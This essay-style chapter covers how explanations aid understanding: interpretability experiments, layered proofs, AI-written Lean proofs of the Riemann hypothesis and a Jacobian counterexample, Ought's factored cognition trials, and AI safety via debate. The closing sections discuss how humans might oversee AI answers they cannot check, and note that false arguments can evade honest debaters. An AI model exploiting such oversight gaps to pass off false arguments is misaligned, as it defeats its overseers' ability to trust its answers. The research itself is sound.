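Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much extra concepts slow readers down in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them rules that a computer had supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A rule might recommend vegetables if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny.

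Each set had four rules and one, three or five compound conditions like the one in that example. Half of the sets spelled out each condition in full in every rule that used it. The other half named each condition on a separate line and used the name in the rules. Each name appeared twice in the rules. Participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked one the computer had made, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect its satisfaction. The analysis covered 62 people who answered 18 questions about meals and 55 who answered 18 about medicines.

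People took longer with names, by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, although the researchers had expected names to save time. Each additional condition added about six seconds in both settings. That figure covers conditions with and without names, so it measures the time needed to evaluate another condition, not to learn a name. In a separate experiment, an additional rule added about one second. The comparison slightly favors rules, because readers could skip those that didn't apply but needed every condition to get the answer.

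Neither the number of conditions nor the use of names had a significant effect on accuracy. The estimates slightly favoured names, but chance could easily explain that. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think that those who found an explanation difficult just took longer over it.

Lage and colleagues conjecture that separate definitions make rules harder to scan. Someone who knows that the alien is nodding can scan the rules for the word "nodding". If the word appears only in a definition, the reader has to find it there, remember the name being defined, and then search the rules for that name. They suggest that highlighting the relevant words might remove this disadvantage. They also mention that reading one long line may simply take less time than reading two shorter ones.

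### How many uses repay a name?

Participants had little chance to benefit from learning the names. Each question was about a different alien, so a participant learned up to five names, saw each one twice in the rules, and then had no further use for them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let c be the time it takes to read a condition in full, d the time to learn its definition and name, and u the time to read the name and recall what it means. With k uses, the full wording costs kc and the name costs d + ku, so the name saves time only if

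k > d / (c − u)

If reading the condition takes 10 seconds, learning the definition takes 12, and recalling it takes 4, the name starts to save time at the third use. If the reader has to look up the definition, so that each use takes 8 seconds, it starts to save time only at the seventh. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a name saves time when it comes up often or when people remember it well. Both are true of merging, since sorting a thousand items takes 999 merges and a learner who has practised merging doesn't need to look it up.

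By the same reasoning, a lemma used only once never saves reading time, because learning it takes at least as long as reading its content once. It could still help, for example by letting the reader check one part of a proof and then stop thinking about it, or by showing the author's plan. An explanation that takes more effort to learn than it saves in use would also fall outside the cognitive window.

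### Proofs in levels

Leron's format puts a summary of the proof at the top and the details in levels below, and it relies heavily on parts that the reader needs only once. Fuller and colleagues used a proof with unfamiliar methods, which suggests some reasons why the format helped students so little.

That proof shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Both versions call any number with that remainder triadic, and any number with a remainder of 1 monadic. Suppose there were only finitely many triadic primes. Multiply together all of them except 3, multiply the result by 4, and add 3. The total, M, is triadic. It isn't divisible by 2 or by any triadic prime, so all its prime factors must be monadic. But a product of monadic numbers is always monadic, which contradicts M being triadic.

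The ordinary version proves the fact about products, then defines M. The version in levels begins by stating what M must achieve, before the reader knows what M is. It then discusses which formula for M might work, checks that the chosen one does, and proves the fact about products last. Both versions contain the same names, so the experiment tested whether readers should learn the purpose of a part before its content. One student in the interviews couldn't tell where M came from, and said the summary made more sense after he had read the level below it.

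The question on which readers of the version with levels did worst may also have favoured readers of the ordinary version. It asked students to suppose that 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes, and to choose the better illustration of the proof. One option argued that none of the four divides M, so M has only monadic factors and is therefore monadic. That follows the ordinary version almost line by line. The other option calculated M as 5,855 and factored it into 5 and 1171, which is triadic. This resembles the summary in the version with levels, according to which there is a triadic prime factor that is not on the list, but it isn't how the proof goes. Students who had read that summary had more reason to pick the second option, so the gap between the two groups may exaggerate how much less they understood.

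Explaining the format made students like it more but did not significantly change their scores on understanding the proofs. Of the 99 students who read a description of the format first, 33 had a favourable opinion of it and 21 an unfavourable one. Of the 101 who did not, 20 had a favourable opinion and 37 an unfavourable one.

Another format had similar trouble. Fuller and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Roy, Alcock and Inglis on "e-proofs", on-screen proofs that highlight the connections between steps and explain them on request. Students who used one did no better than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who heard it in a lecture, both immediately and in a later test. The lecture may have worked better partly because a lecturer can repeat an earlier result when the audience needs it.

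Three of the six students in the main interviews liked having a summary at the top, and two did not. Fuller and colleagues suspect that a summary helps readers who already know the methods it mentions and confuses those who don't. One student put up with the levels in the calculus proof because he had spent a semester on similar arguments, but he absorbed much less of the proof about primes. Fuller and colleagues suggest going through the proof in the usual order and summarizing it afterwards when a class is new to a method.

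## Machine-written proofs: every step checked, the whole not yet understood

Whoever wrote the proof about primes understood it, even though the students struggled with it. In 2026 mathematicians began to receive proofs of famous results that nobody, including the people who released them, had read from beginning to end, although computers had checked every step.

### What Lean checks

Many of these proofs were written in Lean. An author writes the theorem as a short piece of code and the proof as a much longer one. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

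The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, but types "for every even number n". Lean will accept a correct proof of this weaker statement. Other mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, subtraction on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and a formula that looks right may mean something different from what it means on paper. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

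Someone also has to check the proof's assumptions. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry", or add a new axiom. An author who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely one can estimate the number of primes below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628. The size of such errors depends on a function called zeta. For numbers s greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, with real part x. Zeta is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its remaining zeros have real part ½. If so, the error in estimating the number of primes below n grows only about as fast as √n.

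Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on a line or two, is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so mathlib has to assign a value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported on the project that produced this statement, so the statement existed well before anyone could have adapted it to a particular proof.

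On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. They had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files and ran several independent checkers, one of which took about 28 minutes and another just over three. He confirmed that the code proves mathlib's statement and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The day after the announcement, the organizations that coordinate Lean and mathlib development declared full confidence in the proof.

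On 29 November the organization Axiom Math extended the method to further functions. Its code compiles, but according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* it takes three theorems from the literature as extra axioms. Someone still has to check that those axioms match the theorems in the cited papers.

Alpöge did not claim to understand the whole proof. He wrote in his announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he also admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports the mathematician Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof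 seems to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

Many newspapers repeated Alpöge's statement that a written version would fill 250,000 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said three days later that he had been joking about the length. He also acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

The announcement does hint at the main idea. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in another setting. There, the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

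Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers. According to Alpöge, the new proof uses a chain of many theta lifts as a substitute. Theta lifts are operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

### Attempts to explain it

Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician in Zagreb, says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten accounts of the proof's basic ideas appeared within a day. He estimates that they covered the top 15 to 20 per cent of it. The main technical idea, constructing an object called the theta tower, lay much deeper, and he compares reaching it to digging a hole layer by layer.

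Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a longer guide with the help of several AI models. The second version, dated 22 November, had 265 pages, but a central step depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide didn't prove. The Lean code has no such gaps, so if Rubinstein stated the hypotheses correctly, they are presumably true. A reader could follow how the step uses them but had to look elsewhere to find out why they hold.

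Three days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions in Lean, both written by Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The other has about 300,000 and comes with explanations for human readers. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything the final theorem doesn't use. That removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

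Sernau replaced names with their definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications there, and then packaged the result into definitions again. Some parts of the proof also needed new arguments. Removing lemmas usually makes a proof much longer, but it can also expose waste that the division into parts had hidden. Similarly, a program may sort a list in one function and sort it again in the next, because whoever wrote the second function knew only that it would receive a list. The repetition is easy to see once both functions are written out in one place.

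When the shorter versions came out, no mathematician had read either one through. People have since produced accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and another, by Bartosz Naskręcki, of 1,155. According to Root.cz, AI did much of the work on both, and no one has yet reviewed them fully and independently. Slijepčević's team ran several dozen AI agents for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. In the process, the team recognized that the code uses results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, without naming them.

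Other accounts are much shorter. Rubinstein's sets out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The idea resembles Stepanov's, which uses repeated zeros instead of divisibility and degree instead of size.

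On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she drew on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, and left out the computational detail to show the central mechanism.

Within two weeks, mathematicians had accounts of the proof ranging from six pages to more than a thousand. The short accounts can show why someone might try such a proof, but most of the pages go to the hard part, which is constructing objects that are both divisible enough and small enough. Slijepčević thinks a professional could now read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years.

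### Why thousands of lemmas may explain nothing

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 29,500 intermediate results, so a shortage of them isn't the problem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and experts understood his proof long before a computer checked it. According to SiliconANGLE, an internal AI model took 11 days to produce the Lean version, which has 13 million lines, or about 440 for each intermediate result. It is this long partly because a computer needs explanations that mathematicians leave out. Those lines make the proof more certain, but it is hard to see how they would help anyone who already follows Wiles's proof.

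Before people formalize a large proof, they often draw up what Lean users call a blueprint, which shows every statement and which others it depends on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below n. Because the blueprint showed what each statement needed, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could prove individual statements. A blueprint is less help in understanding the proof, because it doesn't show which few statements contain the idea.

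Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, argues that human authors use their choice of lemmas to point out steps that other people could use elsewhere. They also use it to point out the steps that keep the result from being stronger, so that readers know where to look for improvements. A proof in Lean mixes these steps with routine ones, and he repeats the complaint that its code conveys no purpose.

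One of the two proofs that n² + 3n is even could use the lemma that if n = 2k, then n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k). The other could use the lemma that if two whole numbers differ by an odd number, one of them is even. Lean would treat these lemmas alike, but only the second is useful outside its proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the same difficulty on a larger scale. An analysis of the original code found that only 6.6% of it, still more than a million lines, belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that mathlib didn't yet contain. Only one of the files contained any comments, so readers had to work out for themselves which parts were new.

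### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

A few months earlier, Alpöge and Claude had found a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture that was easy to check but still baffling. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that take several numbers and return just as many, each a polynomial in the inputs.

Such a map may be reversible near every point, meaning that two points close together never land in the same place. This alone doesn't stop distant points from landing in the same place. Similarly, when a spiral ramp is seen from above, cars close together are in different places, but one car can be directly above another on the next floor down. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map of complex numbers is reversible near every point, then no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are. To test whether a map is reversible near every point, one calculates its Jacobian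 determinant, which is a polynomial in the inputs, and checks that it is a nonzero constant.

The map that Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026 takes u, v and w to these three numbers:

(1 + uv)³w + v²(1 + uv)(4 + 3uv)
v + 3u(1 + uv)²w + 3uv²(4 + 3uv)
2u − 3u²v − u³w

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with a page of algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also reports a computer check in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean.

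The check doesn't show how anyone could have thought of the map. The next day the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, *What's new*. He uses "digestion" to mean the work mathematicians do to fit a proved result into what they already understand. He points out that the determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18. That means 1,329 coefficients had to vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Others had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted an explanation with less advanced geometry and as few apparent coincidences as possible.

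He starts by separating three requirements. The map should be reversible near every point, it should send distant points to the same place, and it should take three freely chosen numbers as input. He then obtains them one at a time from something familiar, the multiplication of two polynomials. In slightly simplified notation, the product of ax + b and cx² + dx + e is

acx³ + (ad + bc)x² + (ae + bd)x + be

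The map takes the coefficients of the two factors to the coefficients of the product. It sends different inputs to the same output. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, with x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3 as the linear factor.

Doubling one factor and halving the other also gives the same product. Tao rules out this trivial change by requiring a quantity called the resultant, a²e − abd + cb², to be 1. Multiplying the first factor by any nonzero number and dividing the second by it multiplies the resultant by that number. So each pair of factors can be rescaled in exactly one way to make the resultant 1, unless it is zero.

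The resultant is zero exactly when the two factors share a root, so requiring it to be 1 also makes the map reversible near every point. Suppose the linear factor has the root 1 and the quadratic has the roots 2 and 3. A small change to the factors moves the roots only a little, so we can tell from the new product alone that the root near 1 belongs to the linear factor. If both factors had the root 1, the new product could have two roots near 1, and we couldn't tell which belonged to the linear factor.

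Only the third requirement is left. Tao also fixes the coefficient of x² in the product at 1, which leaves three coefficients as output. The input now consists of five numbers that satisfy two equations:

a²e − abd + cb² = 1
ad + bc = 1

If a is not zero, the second equation determines d from a, b and c, and the first then determines e. If a is zero, the equations become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. Tao covers both cases at once by introducing new variables y and z, with b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z. The divisions by a then leave no remainder, so d and e are polynomials in a, y and z. These three variables can take any values, so the map now has all three properties.

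Apart from a change of scale, this is the map that Alpöge and Claude found. The input u is the coefficient a of the linear factor, v is y and w is −2z. The first output is the constant term of the product, and the other two are twice the product's coefficients of x and x³.

The three points that land together no longer look arbitrary. They are the three ways to split x² − 1/4 into a linear and a quadratic factor when the leading coefficients may be zero:

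1 × (x² − 1/4)
(x − 1/2)(x + 1/2)
(−x − 1/2)(−x + 1/2)

A reader who understands this can find more such points, whereas checking the formula alone would not show where to look. For example, the polynomial x(x − 1)(x + 2) = x³ + x² − 2x has the required x² coefficient of 1. Its three splittings correspond to the points (−1/2, 2, 36), (1/3, −4, 0) and (1/6, −4, −288), and the original formula sends all three to (0, −4, 2).

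Tao fixed the coefficient of x² in the product, but he could have fixed some other combination of the product's coefficients. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of choice, and only the kind he used allows three free variables. He writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this. Equations like cb² = 1 and bc = 1 could have had as many as six solutions, but they have one.

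In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the formula more directly, through some simple properties. These properties account for which products of the variables occur in it, but not for their coefficients. In Tao's version, the coefficients come from multiplying two polynomials.

### The quasi-Riemann argument in half a page

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that it says the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above some fixed number less than 1. That number was 7/8 in the first manuscript. It was 11/12 in a second, a weaker result, but people had edited the text to make it more readable. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The full hypothesis limits the error in estimating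 that count to roughly 10¹², and the 7/8 version limits it to roughly 10²¹.

The paper was 49 pages long. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarized the argument in half a page. According to Superinteressante, he also thought that OpenAI's papers on the result were terribly written and that any mathematics journal would reject them outright.

Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had earlier developed some of the proof's techniques. That probably helped Radziwiłł see which steps were routine, and may also be why half a page is enough. For a specialist, the name of a technique can stand for pages of argument, as a word stands for several sounds in Miller's memory experiments. A reader without that background might need more than the original 49 pages.

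Tao's explanation is far longer than the three-line formula it explains, but a reader with little more than school algebra can follow most of it. It supplies some ideas that such readers need and the formula leaves out. Radziwiłł already knew the ideas and needed someone to remove everything else. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will help.

### Five stages, and whether to release unexplained proofs

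In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of a July 2026 lecture, Tao (2026) divides work on a problem into five stages by asking what would go wrong if mathematicians stopped at the earlier ones. If they only generated proofs, many would be wrong, so they also have to verify them. A verified proof may be unintelligible, so somebody has to explain it. Even a clear explanation achieves little unless other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, they incorporate it into textbooks and the general theory, where it should get, in Tao's words, "its right proof rather than its first proof".

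AI and Lean have sped up the first two stages most. Tao expects backlogs after each of them, with more proofs than people can check, more checked proofs than readable ones, and more papers than referees can handle. He thinks AI will get better at explaining proofs, but he also thinks authors and their tools cannot by themselves get other mathematicians to accept a proof.

Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly, and smoother prose doesn't help if it makes the hard steps look like the easy ones. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over Jean Bourgain's papers, and he says that struggling through them taught him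 how Bourgain thought.

Tao concludes from this that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He stated this rule three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well digested they were. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. He expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that it at least had a human author who could help.

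Lehalle mentions a blog post whose title is a blunter version of this complaint: AI had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and humanity had learned nothing so far. The problem was about the motion of fluids. He adds that mathematicians chose it partly because they expected to learn a lot while solving it, but a Lean script doesn't provide that learning. A famous problem loses some of its value if it is solved without anyone learning much.

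The explanation may still come later. Alpöge wrote that he expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and Sernau's version appeared five days after the announcement. A verified proof makes simplifying safer, since Lean can check after every change that the proof still holds. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London distinguishes between knowing that a proof exists and understanding it. But he told WIRED Japan (*AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*) that mathematicians working together could get this one below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

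A result from earlier in the year also supports the reply. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a Claude-written paper about a related problem after two hours because he found it too complicated. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a preprint from that month by Alpöge and R. Furman, which shows that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple and have real part ½, and a new proof of the same result by Lamzouri from September. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI model for the new ideas and overall picture of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself instead of reading the paper directly.

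Early release also let the mathematicians in Zagreb, Waterloo and Berkeley start work on the Riemann proof. If Alpöge had waited to publish the code until he could lecture on the whole proof, as Tao's rule seems to require, they would have had nothing to explain. This is a reason to publish the code early, but it doesn't settle how much credit an unexplained proof deserves, which is closer to what Tao's rule is about. Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to those who explain, referee and rework the result.

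A proof can also be readable but unverified. At almost the same time as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. It also claims to prove the generalized hypothesis, and Vakil says people wrote it without AI. Brian Conrad has spent months examining it, but many experts are withholding judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Lean users have begun to discuss how to turn it into code.

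Slijepčević hopes for a third proof, short enough to show why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have several elegant partial proofs, each missing one or two pieces. He suggests looking in the proof by Alpöge and Claude for an idea that would complete one of them.

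## Arguments divided among people who each see one piece

A professional might need several years to read all of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026. A thousand professionals could each read a thousandth of it in a day or two, but nobody would have read it all. For a proof in Lean, that is little reason to doubt the result, because a computer has checked every step. But most arguments can't be written in Lean. Deciding whether a drug works, or whether a critic liked a film, takes human judgment at many points.

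Factored cognition is the idea of doing such work in small pieces. Someone splits a question into subquestions, and each goes to a person who has a few minutes to answer it and cannot see the whole question. This is more demanding than ordinary teamwork, because a person answering one piece of a physics question need not know that it has anything to do with physics, whereas the engineers who design a car's battery and steering all know they are working on a car.

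### A hundred assistants with fifteen minutes each

The research organization Ought introduces its project *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics she has never heard of, which is too little time to learn the field. Suppose she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the 10,101 people put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. One more layer brings the total to about 250,000 hours.

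The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the limiting case, which he calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he consults a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, since it needs unlimited copies of Hugh, and time has to stop for each one while he waits for an answer.

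HCH interests AI researchers because they can record thousands of ten-minute stretches of somebody's thinking and train a model to imitate them, but they can't do the same with ten years of thinking. If short pieces of thought can be combined to replace long ones, models that imitate the short pieces could answer hard questions together. A later tutorial by Ought, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that people could then supervise the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

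In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano doesn't know whether systems that approximate HCH would be as capable as the AI methods inside them, or whether they would still reflect Hugh's judgment. He sees some tension between the two, because the system can do less when Hugh is more guarded.

HCH also assumes that Hugh can find useful subquestions in the time he has. Rafael Harth, whose essays supplied the earlier chess example, doubts this. People usually find good questions by answering worse ones first. A chess player may study several lines of play before she realizes that her opponent's bishop is the problem, and only then can she ask how to deal with it. In a crude model where each answer increases understanding by 10%, twenty questions multiply it by about 7, and 200 questions multiply it by about 190 million. Someone who thinks for years can ask far more questions in sequence than Hugh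 can in an hour, even if Hugh gets better answers. Hugh could ask a copy which question to ask next, but finding the best question may be as hard as the original problem.

The copies also have to give their answers as text. A copy may notice something very important to the overall question but leave it out because it is only slightly relevant to the question that copy was given.

### Programming in relay

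From September to November 2018, Ought tried a simple version of the idea on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. One problem asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for a new player who had seen none of it. A player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

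The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but many problems got much less time because only 25 had more than five players. Ought did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A single wrong line of code, still there at the end, probably contributed to their failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them.

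The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The test has a simple interface, since it takes a number and returns "yes" or "no". Finding a bug is harder to hand over, because nobody knows which part of the program the next player needs to understand until the bug has been found.

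Players could read everything if they had time, so the relay tested short turns more than it tested separate subquestions.

### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. The judges saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. An argument passed only if every step passed.

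The experts wrote 51 arguments, and 49 of them received at least four judgments on every step. The table shows how many claims the judges accepted when they saw the claim alone, when quotations supported it directly, and when subclaims linked the quotations to the claim.

| Support for the claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
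| Subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the results, separately for each row, so that few false claims would get through. In the last row, a step passed if nearly every judge gave it more than 23%. If a step passes when the median judgment is above 75%, the judges accept 6 of the 24 true claims and 4 of the 25 false ones, which is barely better than guessing. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

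The judges did catch some bad steps. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step that judges rated very low, compared with one of the 24 arguments for true claims. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe what they read.

Nine false claims passed under a third rule, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

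In other cases the evidence was scattered through the review. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on a quotation that called them "rich kids angry at their parents". Remarks throughout the review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, for instance that one of them had graduated from college, but no short quotation corrected the impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic can spend a whole paragraph describing a sympathetic character's bad day, without a word of praise, and leave readers sure that he admires the film, but a judge who sees only two lines of the paragraph can't tell that he does.

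Ought expected larger trees to help, because each step could then be simpler. But when every step must pass, each added step also gives judges another chance to reject a correct argument. If they wrongly reject each sound step 10% of the time, independently of the others, a correct argument passes 66% of the time with four steps but only 12% with twenty.

### What experts know but can't hand over

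When asked how he had solved a hard problem, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said he saw at once that the answer should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, cites such flashes of insight as a hard case for factored cognition, because there seem to be no steps to divide among people.

Harth replies that intuition is ordinary thinking. People catch a ball without knowing how their brains work out where it will land, and the answer to 8 × 5 just comes to mind, yet nobody finds this mysterious. In his view, people speak of intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true and then finds a short proof will cite the proof from then on, even though she believed the conjecture before she had it. All thinking consists of steps whose workings are hidden from the thinker, and some of Ramanujan's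 steps were very large.

As Harth himself points out, this makes intuition less mysterious but no easier to divide. A strong chess player can see at a glance that a position is promising because she has seen thousands of others. One copy of Hugh can't acquire that ability in an hour, and neither can a thousand copies with an hour each, because the experience has to build up in one person. Replacing Hugh with an expert would give every copy a better start, but the copies still couldn't learn much that takes longer than their allotted time.

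Experts also use their knowledge when nobody has asked for it. An expert may say nothing in a meeting until a colleague proposes something she tried last week without success. Under factored cognition, she would have handed in her report and left before the proposal came up, so she couldn't tell the colleague that it had failed.

Judging an argument takes less experience than finding one. Harth divides a short proof from linear algebra into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check without knowing what λ stands for or what the theorem says.

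But many experts can't give their reasons in that form. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people argued about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in many earlier problems. An argument that avoids the concept can be much longer, and the expert may not be able to find a mistake in it.

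### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed to help people judge AI answers too complicated to check directly. Two AI systems argue in short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one version, a debater divides the argument into subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one the judge can settle.

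*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of code. The opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a line that calls a library, and then to which version of the library the program uses, which the judge can look up. If every claim has ten subclaims and there are six levels of subclaims, the lowest level has a million claims, but the debate follows only one path down to it. This works as long as the honest debater can pick the faulty subclaim at each level.

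The experiments showed that honest debaters often can't find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. They can know this because any number that fails a test every prime passes is not prime. For every prime p above 2, for example, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. The tests used in practice are more refined, but they can also leave the factors unknown.

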